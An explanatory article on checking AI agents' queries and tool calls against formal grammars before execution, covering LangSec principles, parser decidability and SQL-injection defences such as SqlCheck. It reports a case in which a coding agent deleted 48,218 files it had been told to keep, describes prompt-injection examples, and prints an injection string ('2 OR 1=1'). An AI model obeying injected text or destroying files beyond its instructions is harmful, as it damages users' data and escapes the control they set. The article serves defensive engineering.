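# Checking model-generated code and queries by grammar before they run

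## What it means to check an agent's output by grammar

An AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out the actions the model writes. When the model writes a database query, a shell command or a program, running it has the same consequences as if a person had typed it. Grammar checking can limit those consequences by parsing the text before it runs and rejecting anything that doesn't fit a predefined grammar. Compilers have long rejected malformed programs in the same way.

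Checking output by grammar is an old technique with a new use, because agents now act more than they used to. *How are AI Agents used?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that act on outside systems, rather than read or analyse, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads.

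Suppose an online shop's support agent is acting for customer 17 in the current conversation. The agent can query the table `orders(id, customer_id, total, status)` and issue refunds by calling the tool `refund(order_id, amount)`.

### From model text to action

Suppose customer 17 complains that order 5021 arrived broken. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Tool calls usually come in JSON, a text format for named values:

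```
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 5021, "amount": 40}}
```

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents can generate, defines a tool invocation this way, as a tool name plus argument-value pairs that the agent's runtime parses and executes. No money has moved when the model finishes writing the call. The runtime can pass the text straight to the executor, which carries it out (the payment service here, or the database for a query), or first to a checker that accepts or rejects it. In *ActGov* (2026), an authorisation framework for agents, the model may propose any call, but the call goes no further until the framework has validated it.

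Designers differ on what should follow a rejection. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine, returns the denial to the agent so that the agent can correct itself without involving the user. This spares the user repeated questions, but it also allows the model unlimited attempts, so a checker of this kind should have no gaps that repeated attempts could expose.

### Language, grammar, parser, parse tree

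In the formal sense a language is a set of strings. Most interesting languages are infinite, so nobody can list them, and a grammar does the job instead: a finite set of rules that generates exactly the strings of the language. Here is a grammar for a very small part of SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```
query  → SELECT column FROM table WHERE column = number
column → id | customer_id | total | status
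table  → orders
number → digit | digit number
digit  → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
```

A name to the left of an arrow can give way to any of the alternatives on its right, which the bars separate. Everything else stands for itself. Someone who starts from `query` and keeps replacing names until none is left can arrive at `SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17`. A parser works in the other direction. It takes a finished string, decides whether the rules could have produced it, and recovers the structure as a parse tree, which shows which rule produced which part:

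```
query
├── SELECT
├── column ── total
├── FROM
├── table ── orders
├── WHERE
├── column ── customer_id
├── =
└── number
    ├── digit ── 1
    └── number
        └── digit ── 7
```

The parser rejects `DROP TABLE orders`, which would destroy the table, because the command has no tree under these rules. The grammar's author did not need to anticipate `DROP`. When a string does parse, a checker can use its tree to find which column a number is compared with. A text search for "17" cannot do this, because it matches both `WHERE total = 17` and `WHERE customer_id = 17`.

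Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, name three properties that a parser should have. A parser is sound if it accepts only strings in its language, complete if it accepts all of them, and terminating if it halts on every string. For a security check, unsoundness is much worse than incompleteness, because it lets through strings that the parser's author believed impossible, whereas incompleteness causes the parser to reject some valid strings. Whether a parser can have all three properties depends on the language's place in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the computing power needed to recognise them.

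### Four things that "it passed" can mean

In the weakest sense, checking an agent's output by grammar means checking that the string is well formed. Any SQL parser will reject `SELECT total FROM WHERE`. Passing this check is very little evidence of safety, since `DROP TABLE orders` is also well formed.

A stricter check asks whether the string uses only permitted names and operations. The small grammar above does this too, because `SELECT` is its only operation and `orders` its only table. It defines a permitted sublanguage, the part of SQL that the checker accepts. But it also accepts `SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 18`, which shows customer 17 what somebody else spent. The repair is to change the first rule:

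```
query → SELECT column FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17
```

The language has now shrunk from infinitely many strings to four, one for each column, and none of them touches another customer's row.

A grammar check does not establish what the string will do when it runs. The effect of those four queries is almost entirely clear from their text. The effect of the refund call is not, because the digits 5021 don't show whose order that is or whether the shop has already refunded it. The checker has to look in the `orders` table. A case from September 2026 shows how much an effect can depend on things outside the text. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), relaying a report in TechRadar Pro, describes a developer who asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to test fixes on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were really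 pointers to the working files, and a command to delete a folder reads the same whether the folder is a copy or a pointer. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 files that it should have kept.

Finally, someone might want to know whether the action serves the user's purpose. Suppose customer 17 asks when a parcel will arrive, and the agent refunds 40 on customer 17's own order. The call is well formed, the tool is permitted, and the effect is exactly what the call describes, but the customer didn't ask for a refund. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) makes the same point about email: a call to the same tool may be fine when the message body depends only on a public document, but unsafe when it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. A grammar can reflect only as much of the purpose as somebody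 wrote into the language beforehand, which in practice is not much.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the format, meaning and permissions of a model-generated call "can fail independently". A vendor who reports that every call matches its schema has therefore shown only that the format is correct, which is the easiest of the three to check.

### What a bound is

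Bounding an agent here means having a statement that is true of every output the checker accepts, regardless of why the model produced it. For the four-string language, one such statement is that every accepted query reads one column of customer 17's orders and changes nothing. Anyone can confirm this by reading the four strings. For an infinite language, the proof has to use the grammar's rules, but the statement is of the same kind. Because the statement is only about strings, it stays true when the shop switches to a new model or an attacker invents a new trick. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) similarly defines security in general by what computations can and cannot occur "under all possible inputs".

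Most published defences are instead supported by a measured rate. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found that two open-weights models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attack episodes, while a deterministic check outside the model admitted 1.3% and 7.7%. This is a large improvement, but it was measured only on the attacks they tried.

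A bound holds only if the parser is sound, the executor parses the string into the same structure as the checker does, and the names mean what the author of the grammar thought they meant. Soundness is relative to the chosen language, so even a bound that holds can be poor. If the language is too wide, a sound parser will produce false accepts, which are harmful outputs that it lets through, and if the language is too narrow, it will produce false blocks, which are harmless outputs that it refuses.

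### Where bad output comes from

Some bad output is simply a mistake. The deleted files are an example, because no attacker was involved and the developer had given the right instructions.

Prompt injection can shape an agent's output, because text that the model reads as data can steer what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text meant as data changes the structure of a query. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the data separate from the instructions. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a short chunk of text) from the text so far. David C concludes that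 prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Legitimate businesses can inject prompts too. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, as an anti-abuse measure, and has said it will stop.

The remaining possibility is that the model pursues an aim of its own. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) calls this kind of risk "architectural", meaning that the goals implicit in a system's design and training may diverge from what security requires. It lists architectural risks alongside accidental ones, which are mistakes, and malicious ones, which it says arise when someone modifies a model to favour harmful outputs, for instance by jailbreaking it or poisoning its training data. The paper describes a model's goals as currently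 unknowable and unmodifiable. A checker can be justified without so strong a claim, because the shop cannot tell from a request to refund 400 on order 5021 whether the model misread the total, obeyed a planted instruction or pursued an aim of its own.

A check that ignores the source of an output does not have to determine why the agent produced it. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as an untrusted component that may misunderstand its task, follow injected text or attempt arbitrary actions, and their guarantee does not depend on its reasoning. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a system built on the same principle, which invokes or withholds an action "independent of what the LLM does". David C similarly advises developers to put deterministic safeguards on what the system can do, rather than rely on keeping malicious text away from the model.

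A check that looks only at the string must give the same string the same verdict. If customer 17 deserves a refund of 40, and a planted instruction could ask for exactly that refund, the checker must pass both or block both. The source of a bad string also affects how much harm a gap in the language can do. A mistaken model may hit a gap only rarely, by accident, but an attacker will look for one, and so might a model with its own aim. Good performance against honest errors is therefore not enough reason to trust a checker against attackers or models with their own aims.

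### The case for AI security as a LangSec problem

LangSec, short for language-theoretic security, is a research programme that predates agents. LangSec's *Language-theoretic Security* attributes the insecurity of the internet to ad hoc input handling, with validation code scattered through each program. Its remedy is to treat all valid input as a formal language and write the input-handling code as a recogniser for that language, which must finish before any processing begins. This rests on the idea, stated in the call for papers of LangSec (2026), that any software that processes input is an interpreter and its inputs are programs. Sassaman and colleagues apply this to SQL injection, which they describe as a query that is valid for the database in isolation but invalid given the database's role in the larger application. `DROP TABLE orders` from a support agent fits that description.

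Von Hippel, of the startup Benchify, and Miyazono, of Atlas Computing, argue that securing today's AI systems is inherently this kind of problem. They consider three defences: aligning the model, having humans review its output, and specifying objective properties of the output and checking them. They expect review to fail as outputs grow more complex and commercial pressure mounts, and they doubt that alignment will arrive in time. That leaves checking, and they observe that two features of current systems suit it well, namely structured output, where the model must produce JSON or XML of a set shape, and tool use.

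The parsers that read structured outputs tend to grow feature by feature, with little thought for security, and they usually run alongside the main application without isolation. An attacker could induce the model to emit a malformed object that exploits a bug in the parser. With tools, the task is to enforce policies on calls, for example that a database tool never deletes data or that a weather tool makes no more than 100 queries per second.

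To show that this matters in practice, they asked Maitai, a company that hosts and routes language models, to analyse its customer traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls, with minimal overlap, so roughly half of the traffic used one or the other. Other providers' customers may behave differently. They also surveyed five founders of startups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and they call the results "anecdotal at best". Four of the five used structured outputs or specialised languages, and only one had written a custom parser. If anything, that counts against the worry about home-made parsers, though five people are too few to settle it.

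Von Hippel and Miyazono's argument about parsers seems right, and it is ordinary LangSec applied to a new source of hostile input. Their argument about tools is more mixed. A grammar can largely keep deletions out of SQL, provided that the functions a query may call have no side effects of their own. But a grammar that checks one call at a time cannot enforce a limit of 100 queries per second, because each call is valid by itself. The checker also needs a counter and a clock. One could treat the whole history of calls as one long string and write a grammar for that, but few engineers would think of a rate limiter as a parser. Where a policy is too hard to enforce, Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest a sandbox, an isolated environment for the tool. The field has not settled how far the approach works either. According to the abstracts of its May 2026 workshop (LangSec, 2026), Hugo O'Connor presented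 a message language for agents that stays within a class of grammars that parsers can handle reliably, even when agents extend it, and a panel discussed whether LangSec can help AI.

Their case is most convincing for databases. They cite attacks in which a planted prompt leads the model to write a harmful query, and the tool runs the raw SQL without first making it conform to a safe, predefined sublanguage. For the shop's agent, such a sublanguage can be as small as four strings, but a useful agent will need many more.

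## Choosing a language that a checker can decide

Anyone building a checker first has to decide how expressive the language of permitted actions may be. It could be as small as the four queries about customer 17's orders or as large as all of SQL or Python. Formal language theory helps in choosing between these extremes, because a language's place in the Chomsky hierarchy determines which questions about it an algorithm can answer.

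### The Chomsky hierarchy

The linguist Noam Chomsky set out four classes of formal languages in the 1950s, each containing the one before. Later work added many more, which *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026) fits into one map. Two of the additions, finite languages and deterministic context-free languages, are as useful to a checker's designer as the original four.

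A finite language is one that somebody could in principle write out in full, like the four queries, so its checker can be a lookup table. Most real formats are technically finite too, because they cap message length, but Lucas and colleagues note that a lookup table for one could need more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

A regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognize. This is a machine with a fixed set of states and no other memory. It reads a string one character at a time, moves to a state after each, and accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. Whole numbers such as `5021` form a regular language. The machine starts in a non-accepting state, moves to an accepting one at the first digit, stays there for further digits, and moves to a permanent rejecting state at anything else. Regular expressions, in their textbook form, describe the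 same class of languages. A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to unlimited depth, because each extra level would require more states.

Deterministic context-free languages allow such nesting. The machine that recognizes them, a deterministic pushdown automaton, is a finite automaton with a stack (a memory that gives access only to the top item). It never has more than one possible move. To check brackets, it adds an item at every `(`, removes one at every `)`, and accepts if the stack is empty at the end. It accepts `(()())` and rejects `(()`. JSON and search filters with nested conditions, such as `(late and (large or fragile))`, are in this class. Parsing takes time proportional to the length of the string.

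Context-free languages in general need a pushdown automaton that may have several possible moves at once, and that accepts a string if any sequence of moves leads to acceptance. An example is the set of even-length palindromes over two letters, such as `abba`:

```
P → a P a | b P b | (nothing)
```

The machine can put the first half of the string on the stack and compare it with the second half. But nothing in the string marks the middle, so the machine could switch from storing to comparing at any position. General-purpose parsers for this class take time that grows with the cube of the string's length.

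Each of these palindromes has exactly one parse tree, so the grammar is unambiguous, but no deterministic pushdown automaton recognises the language. Sassaman and colleagues wrongly treat unambiguous and deterministic grammars as the same. Every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar, but some languages with unambiguous grammars, including this one, are not deterministic.

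Context-sensitive languages need a linear bounded automaton, which can read and rewrite a working memory about as long as the input. One example is the set of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, such as `aabbcc`. A stack can match the b's against the a's, but doing so empties it, leaving nothing to compare the c's with. Length fields also go beyond context-free languages. If a number gives the count of letters that follow, `3aaa` is valid and `2aaa` is not. Recognising a context-sensitive language can take exponential time, but length fields alone are much easier. Lucas and colleagues describe a class of languages with length fields that parsers can recognise in linear time.

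The recursively enumerable languages are at the top. A Turing machine, a general model of computation with unlimited memory, can recognize any of them. One example is the set of all programs that eventually stop. A Turing machine can confirm that a program belongs to this set by running it until it stops, but if the program never stops, the test never ends. A checker has to be able to reject as well as accept, so it cannot use a language like this.

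The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by how hard their strings are to recognise, not by what those strings do when they run. Lisp's syntax is little more than nested brackets, yet Lisp programs can compute anything a Turing machine can.

### Membership, equivalence and containment

A checker decides whether each output belongs to the language, which is the membership question. Building and maintaining checkers raises two more questions. If the checker and the executor have separate parsers, their builders will want to know whether both accept the same language, which is the equivalence question. If the shop revises its grammar, it may want to be sure that every string in the new language was also in the old one, which is the containment question. The table shows whether an algorithm can answer each question correctly in every case.

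| Class | Membership | Equivalence | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | yes | yes | yes |
| Deterministic context-free | yes | yes | no |
| Context-free | yes | no | no |
| Context-sensitive | yes | no | no |
| Recursively enumerable | no | no | no |

A "no" means that no algorithm works for every pair of languages, though particular pairs may be easy. The two results in the second row came decades apart. *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars* (Jančar, 2010) reports that containment was found undecidable in the 1960s, while the equivalence question, posed at the same time, stayed open until Géraud Sénizergues proved equivalence decidable in 1997. For nondeterministic pushdown automata, both questions are undecidable, as *Decision Problems for Deterministic Pushdown Automata on Infinite Words* (2014) notes.

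Sénizergues's result is the main reason LangSec recommends stopping at deterministic context-free languages. Momot, Bratus and colleagues observe in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016) that most systems contain several parsers for the same protocol and that security often depends on their agreement. No algorithm can test for this agreement in general beyond deterministic context-free languages. The shorter advice in *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans*, "Context Free or Regular!", omits "deterministic", so following it doesn't guarantee that agreement can be tested. Showing that a grammar is unambiguous doesn't ensure that Sénizergues's theorem applies either. A designer can instead use a parser generator to test whether the grammar is LR(1), meaning that a parser can always choose its next step by looking one symbol ahead. Any LR(1) grammar defines a deterministic context-free language.

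The equivalence result has limited practical use. As of 2018, the best known upper bound on the time needed to decide equivalence was a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the input (Jančar, *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars*). Momot and colleagues concede that developers could hardly verify their parsers this way. The theorem also concerns automata and grammars, so applying it to a hand-written parser requires first working out which grammar the code implements. Even if two parsers accept the same strings, they can build different trees. Momot and colleagues recommend generating parsers from the formal grammar, which makes it much easier to ensure that they agree than testing them afterwards does.

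Containment probably matters more to the person who maintains a checker, and it can be decided in some cases despite the general result. Two small finite languages can be compared string by string. Visibly pushdown languages, in which each input symbol alone determines whether the machine adds to the stack or removes from it, have decidable containment if both languages treat the same symbols as brackets. JSON is one of them. A context-free grammar can also be tested against a regular policy, such as "names no table except `orders`". An algorithm intersects the grammar's language with the set of strings that violate the policy, then tests whether the result is empty. If it is, every string that the grammar generates obeys the policy. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Eric Alata and Pierre-François Gimenez presented faster algorithms for this kind of intersection, partly for detecting injection.

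### The LangSec rules and seven ways to break them

LangSec's first rule is to recognize the whole input before processing any of it. A tool server breaks this rule if it runs the first call in a batch while still reading the second. The first call may already have transferred money by the time the server finds that the second is malformed.

Another LangSec principle is to use the least expressive language that does the job. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman and colleagues, argues that "computational power is privilege" and that designers should grant it as sparingly as any other privilege. If no action needs nested data, the language shouldn't allow nesting, and the parser shouldn't be stronger than the language requires. Designers can apply a test from Momot and colleagues without knowing the theory. An input format is too complex to be safe if it is too complex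 for BNF, the usual notation for grammars like the ones here.

Finally, a parser should not repair bad input. A parser that adds a missing brace, or drops a field it doesn't recognise, accepts strings outside its grammar, and attackers can use the repair to turn a harmless-looking string into a harmful one. This rule departs from Jon Postel's advice in the TCP specification, which early internet engineers followed, that programs should be liberal in what they accept. If a developer has to support a client that writes bad input, Momot and colleagues advise adding the bad form to the grammar, where reviewers can see it. Developers have less reason to repair input from an agent than from most other clients, because the checker can return an error and the model can write the call again.

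Momot and colleagues sort the resulting errors into seven classes:

- Shotgun parsing scatters checks through the processing code, so that the program has already acted on part of a bad input when it finds the fault.
- Non-minimalist input handling gives the parser more power than the task needs, as when the search engine Elasticsearch accepted scripts in a general-purpose language and tried to filter out the dangerous ones.
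- An input language beyond deterministic context-free makes it hard to establish that any parser for it is correct.
- Differing interpretations arise when two components read the same bytes as different structures, which once let attackers make Android verify one set of package contents and install another.
- An incomplete specification leaves each programmer to decide what some inputs mean.
- An overloaded field has a second meaning for certain values, as it would if a refund `amount` of 0 meant "refund everything".
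- Permissive processing accepts input that the program should have rejected, which is how the Heartbleed bug arose in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that answered requests whose stated length was false.

They then reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL reported between January 2015 and June 2016, and estimated that avoiding these errors would have prevented 35. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to permissive processing. The total may be generous, because the people who devised the classes made these judgements after the fact. The breakdown is more informative. They attributed none of the 47 to an excessively complex language, even though OpenSSL reads certificates in ASN.1, a format that Lucas and colleagues place outside the context-free languages. On this evidence, a designer gains most from parsing input fully and rejecting anything invalid, and the exact class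 of the language matters less.

### A grammar for the refund call

The refund tool can follow all these rules with a very small language. Suppose that the shop gives its orders four-digit numbers and lets the agent refund whole amounts up to 99:

```
CALL    → {"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": ORDER, "amount": SUM}}
ORDER   → NONZERO DIGIT DIGIT DIGIT
SUM     → NONZERO | NONZERO DIGIT
NONZERO → 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
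DIGIT   → 0 | NONZERO
```

The notation is the same as for the small SQL grammar, with the names in capitals. Spaces are part of the string in the first rule, but in the others they only separate the names. The grammar accepts the refund for the broken order:

```
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 5021, "amount": 40}}
```

It rejects both of these:

```
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 5021, "amount": 400}}
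{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 5021, "amount": 40, "amount": 90}}
```

The first fails because `SUM` has no three-digit alternative. The second repeats a field. Many JSON parsers accept this, but they don't all keep the same copy, so a looser checker might approve 40 while the payment service paid 90.

The language contains 9,000 × 99 = 891,000 strings, each a request for a single refund of between 1 and 99 on an order with a four-digit number. Because the language is finite, it is regular, even though its strings contain braces. One regular expression can therefore check whether a string belongs to it, provided the expression must match the whole string. A program could also list every string, so the shop can compare two versions of this grammar by brute force.

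This strictness causes some false blocks. The grammar rejects a call with an extra space or with the two arguments in the other order, although the payment service would treat it the same way. Momot and colleagues allow for canonicalisation, a separate step before validation that converts the input into one standard form. The checker can then apply the strict grammar to that form, as long as the payment service receives the same form.

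### A message language that agents can extend

A fixed grammar suits a shop with one refund tool. Agents from different organisations may need to agree on new kinds of message as they work, and each extension could move their shared language into a class that is harder to check. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026), from the 2026 LangSec workshop, describes an extensible message language in which every message, including those that define extensions, is deterministic context-free.

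CBCL messages are bracketed lists. The core has eight message types, such as `tell` and `ask`. An agent can define a dialect, which is a named set of new message types, each with a template for turning it into core messages. In O'Connor's example a logistics dialect defines `track-shipment`, and the following message expands into a `tell` message to a tracking service:

```
(lang logistics (track-shipment "PKG-123" :route "A->B"))
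```

A receiving agent installs a dialect only if the dialect obeys three rules. Its templates may not refer to themselves, directly or through one another, so expansion cannot loop. It must declare resource limits of at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of verification. It may not redefine a core message type. O'Connor tried a dialect that redefined `tell` and others that expanded without end, and the implementation rejected them all.

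Adding a dialect to a deterministic context-free language may take it out of that class. The union of two such languages may need a nondeterministic machine, because the start of a string may not show which of the two it comes from. CBCL avoids this by requiring every dialect message to begin with `lang` and the dialect's name. The name determines which grammar applies to the rest, so the machine still has at most one possible move at each step.

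O'Connor proved this with 176 theorems in about 5,400 lines of Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically. The proofs show that the parser always halts and accepts exactly the messages in the formal grammar, and that the checks for the three rules are sound. They also show that parsing, validation and verification together return a result for every input. Finally, they show that installing a dialect that passes the checks keeps the language deterministic context-free, assuming no two dialects on the same agent share a name.

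The proofs do not cover the roughly 11,000 lines of Rust that O'Connor wrote for practical use. That code has only tests, some of which compare the Rust parser with one extracted from the Lean proofs. The proofs also do not cover what a message means, what an agent's tools do with it, or how agents decide which signing keys to trust. Application code has to handle some checks that a shop would want but the templates cannot express, such as whether an invoice's total equals the sum of its lines, or whether a reply belongs to an earlier conversation.

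O'Connor argues that CBCL deals with a cause of prompt injection because its parser never confuses instructions with data. This argument goes further than the proofs. The parser does keep the two separate, but a message such as `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")` carries free text, which can still steer Bob if Bob is a language model. *CoordX Types* (2026), a paper on a type system for shared records, describes a similar gap in FIPA-ACL, an older agent language that defined the envelope of a message but left the language of its contents open. CBCL specifies far more than FIPA-ACL did, but it also leaves the contents of strings open.

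### When the grammar is wrong

A parser can implement its grammar perfectly and still let harmful input through if the grammar is wrong. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) reviews vulnerabilities from the summer of 2020 and identifies several that attackers could trigger with valid input, which a check against the official format would not have stopped. One was a picture that made some Android phones restart endlessly when the owner set it as wallpaper, because the colour values of one pixel caused an overflow when the phone converted them to another colour format. Another, SigRed, had been in Windows' DNS server for 17 years. The server stored the length of a record in a 16-bit number, and an attacker could construct a valid record too long for that number, which made the server copy the record into too small a space.

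Ali and colleagues recommend narrowing the grammar to the inputs that the program handles safely, or fixing the program so that it handles everything in the grammar. They also say developers need better tools for finding where the grammar and the program differ. Even specialists make mistakes with small grammars. Lucas and colleagues report that the paper introducing parsing expression grammars, a popular notation for parsers, contained an error in an example that went uncorrected for nearly a decade.

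This objection is weaker against an agent's checker than against a DNS server. The server has to accept whatever the standard allows, whereas the shop can leave out anything it hasn't tested. Its grammar allows only 99 amounts, so the shop could try them all on a test copy of the payment service. But even with a short grammar, the shop can misunderstand how the executor interprets its input. If the payment service reads each amount in the currency of the order, 99 may mean 99 yen or 99 Kuwaiti dinars, and the limit in the grammar is not the limit the shop intended.

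### When accepted text reaches another interpreter

*LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) divides input flaws into two kinds. Processing flaws are bugs in the program that handles the input, such as a buffer overflow in a parser. Forwarding flaws arise when a program passes input on to another system that interprets it, such as a database, a shell or a web browser. SQL injection is a forwarding flaw, because the database parses and runs the query correctly, but the application has given an untrusted user access to the database's features. Removing every parser bug would therefore leave forwarding flaws in place. Poll observes that nearly all the work at LangSec's workshops had been on parser bugs.

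Forwarding flaws are the more important kind for agents, because software forwards every tool call that a model writes. A grammar check limits what reaches the first executor, but any free text inside an accepted call can cause the same problem further on. Suppose the shop adds a `reason` field to the refund call and allows any string of up to 200 characters. The payment service might paste the reason into an SQL query, where the database would parse it as SQL. A staff page might display it, and the browser would parse it as HTML. If another agent summarises the day's refunds, the reason becomes a possible prompt injection. These problems can occur even though the refund language is still finite.

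Poll's main remedy is to reduce the power of the interface between the two systems, as parameterised queries do. Poll also advises programmers to stop using plain strings for everything. If a program gives SQL, HTML and file names separate types, and does the same for trusted and untrusted text, the compiler can refuse to mix them. Escaping dangerous characters as soon as text arrives is a poor substitute, because the program may not yet have determined where the text will go, and each destination needs different escaping. PHP once had a setting that escaped all incoming data this way, which its developers removed in 2012. Some shotgun parsing still seems unavoidable to Poll, since the second system has to parse what it receives.

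For the refund call, the shop could replace the free text with a fixed list:

```
REASON → "damaged" | "late" | "wrong item"
```

The shop can test all three strings in every system that will receive them, though staff no longer see the customer's own words. Other actions need free text, such as searching for a customer by surname. If a program has to build a query around such text, a checker can parse the finished query with the database's own grammar and see whether the text is still a single piece of data. Dejector, Meredith Patterson's 2005 defence against SQL injection, is based on this idea.

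## Checking queries built from a trusted template

The best-developed use of grammar checking as a security measure is the defence of databases against SQL injection. Many web applications build queries by inserting whatever the user types into a template that a programmer wrote in advance. If the program inserts this input carelessly, the user can rewrite the query. *Using Parse Tree Validation to Prevent SQL Injection Attacks* (Buehrer, Weide and Sivilotti, 2005) cites the case of the retailer Petco, where a flaw of this kind exposed 500,000 credit cards and led to a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. An agent's tool builds queries the same way if it inserts the model's argument into a developer's template.

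### How an input changes the parse tree

Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, use the example of an online store that keeps its customers' card numbers. A customer can list their cards of one type, and the store's program builds this query:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

The user supplied `John` and `2`, and the programmer wrote everything else. The program doubles any quotation mark in the input, so that nobody can end the string around the name early. This doesn't protect the card type, which is a number and has no quotation marks around it. If the user sends `2 OR 1=1` instead of `2`, the query becomes:

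```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2 OR 1=1
```

SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, and 1 always equals 1, so the condition is true for every row. The database returns every card number in the table.

A simplified grammar for conditions is enough to show what happened:

```
condition  → condition OR term | term
term       → term AND comparison | comparison
comparison → value = value
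value      → name | number | 'text'
```

The honest query's condition has this parse tree, with the first comparison abbreviated:

```
condition
└── term
    ├── term
    │   └── comparison ── uname = 'John'
    ├── AND
    └── comparison
        ├── value ── name ── cardtype
        ├── =
        └── value ── number ── 2
```

The altered query's condition has this one:

```
condition
├── condition
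│   └── term
│       ├── term
│       │   └── comparison ── uname = 'John'
│       ├── AND
│       └── comparison ── cardtype = 2
├── OR
└── term
    └── comparison ── 1 = 1
```

In the first tree, the node `number` covers only the input `2`. No node in the second tree covers exactly the input `2 OR 1=1`, because the `2` is part of the comparison with `cardtype`, while `OR` and `1=1` are attached at the top of the tree. The only node above all three pieces is the topmost `condition`, which also covers text that the programmer wrote.

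### A definition of injection

Su and Wassermann define a query as an injection attack if it has a valid parse tree and at least one input in it is not a valid syntactic form. An input is a valid syntactic form if some node of the tree covers exactly that input and the node's symbol belongs to a set U that the programmer has chosen.

The definition requires a valid tree because the database could not run a query without one. It also takes into account where each input appears in the whole query, since the same text can be a command in one place and data in another. For example, `DROP TABLE employee` is dangerous as a statement but harmless as a quoted search term.

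The set U is the security policy. If it contains only `number` and `text`, users can supply only plain values. Some applications need a wider policy. Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets users save and reuse search conditions, so an entire condition is legitimate input. Even a condition that is always true does no harm there, because conditions only filter bug reports. Adding `condition` to U allows saved searches but still blocks a search with a second command attached to its end.

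### Mark, augment, parse, strip

A finished query is a plain string, with no record of which characters came from the user. Su and Wassermann's tool, SqlCheck, supplies that record and then tests the definition by parsing:

1. The program puts a mark on each side of every input before using it. With `⟦` and `⟧` as the marks, the honest query ends in `uname='⟦John⟧' AND cardtype=⟦2⟧`.
2. SqlCheck's builder augments the SQL grammar, which only has to happen once. Each symbol in U gains an alternative form with marks around it, and marks can occur nowhere else.
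3. SqlCheck tries to parse the marked query with the augmented grammar.
4. If parsing fails, SqlCheck blocks the query. If it succeeds, SqlCheck strips the marks and sends the query to the database.

When U contains `number` and `text`, the augmented grammar replaces the last rule above with these:

```
value   → name | number* | 'text*'
number* → number | ⟦ number ⟧
text*   → text | ⟦ text ⟧
```

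The altered query contains `cardtype=⟦2 OR 1=1⟧`. The parser reads the opening mark and the number 2. The grammar then allows only a closing mark, but the next symbol is `OR`, so parsing fails.

In practice, the marks must survive the application's own input filters, which often remove punctuation, so SqlCheck uses two random four-letter strings. Excluding dictionary words leaves 384,555 possible strings, and Su and Wassermann estimate that a user would type one of the marks by accident in about one session in 19,000. For the grammar they used, parsing time grows linearly with query length.

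### What the theorem covers

Su and Wassermann prove that, for all inputs, the algorithm permits a query if and only if the query belongs to the SQL grammar and is not an attack under their definition. The checker is therefore sound and complete. The theorem covers inputs nobody has thought of yet, so it provides a bound, not just a measured success rate.

But the theorem only connects the algorithm to the definition. It does not show that the definition includes every harmful query. It also assumes that the database uses the same SQL grammar as the proof, although the grammars can differ in practice. The definition refers to "the" parse tree of a query, so the grammar must give each query only one parse tree.

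The programmer must also mark every input, including text the program saved earlier and now reads back from the database, and send every query through the checker. Su and Wassermann did not address how to guarantee this, and they added the marks and checks to their test applications by hand. Users must also be unable to forge the marks. The version they tested was vulnerable to someone who tried every possible mark, and their proposed fix is to escape any mark that appears in the input.

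### The SqlCheck test

Su and Wassermann tested SqlCheck on five web applications, each with a PHP and a JSP version: an employee directory, an events tracker, a classifieds site, a club portal and a bookstore. Another research group, Halfond and Orso, supplied the inputs. They had compiled the attacks from security advisories and other published sources, and all the attacks had worked against the unprotected applications.

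For each language, SqlCheck allowed all 3,824 legitimate queries and blocked all 18,424 attacks. The average check took between 2.5 and 3.8 milliseconds, depending on the application, on a laptop-class processor of the time.

The theorem implied a perfect score, so the test mainly shows that the implementation had no serious bugs. Su and Wassermann point out that the attacks "were not written by attackers attempting to defeat" their particular mechanism. The test also couldn't show much about whether the definition was right, because the attacks were of the familiar kind that had inspired it.

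### Whether changed structure is the right test

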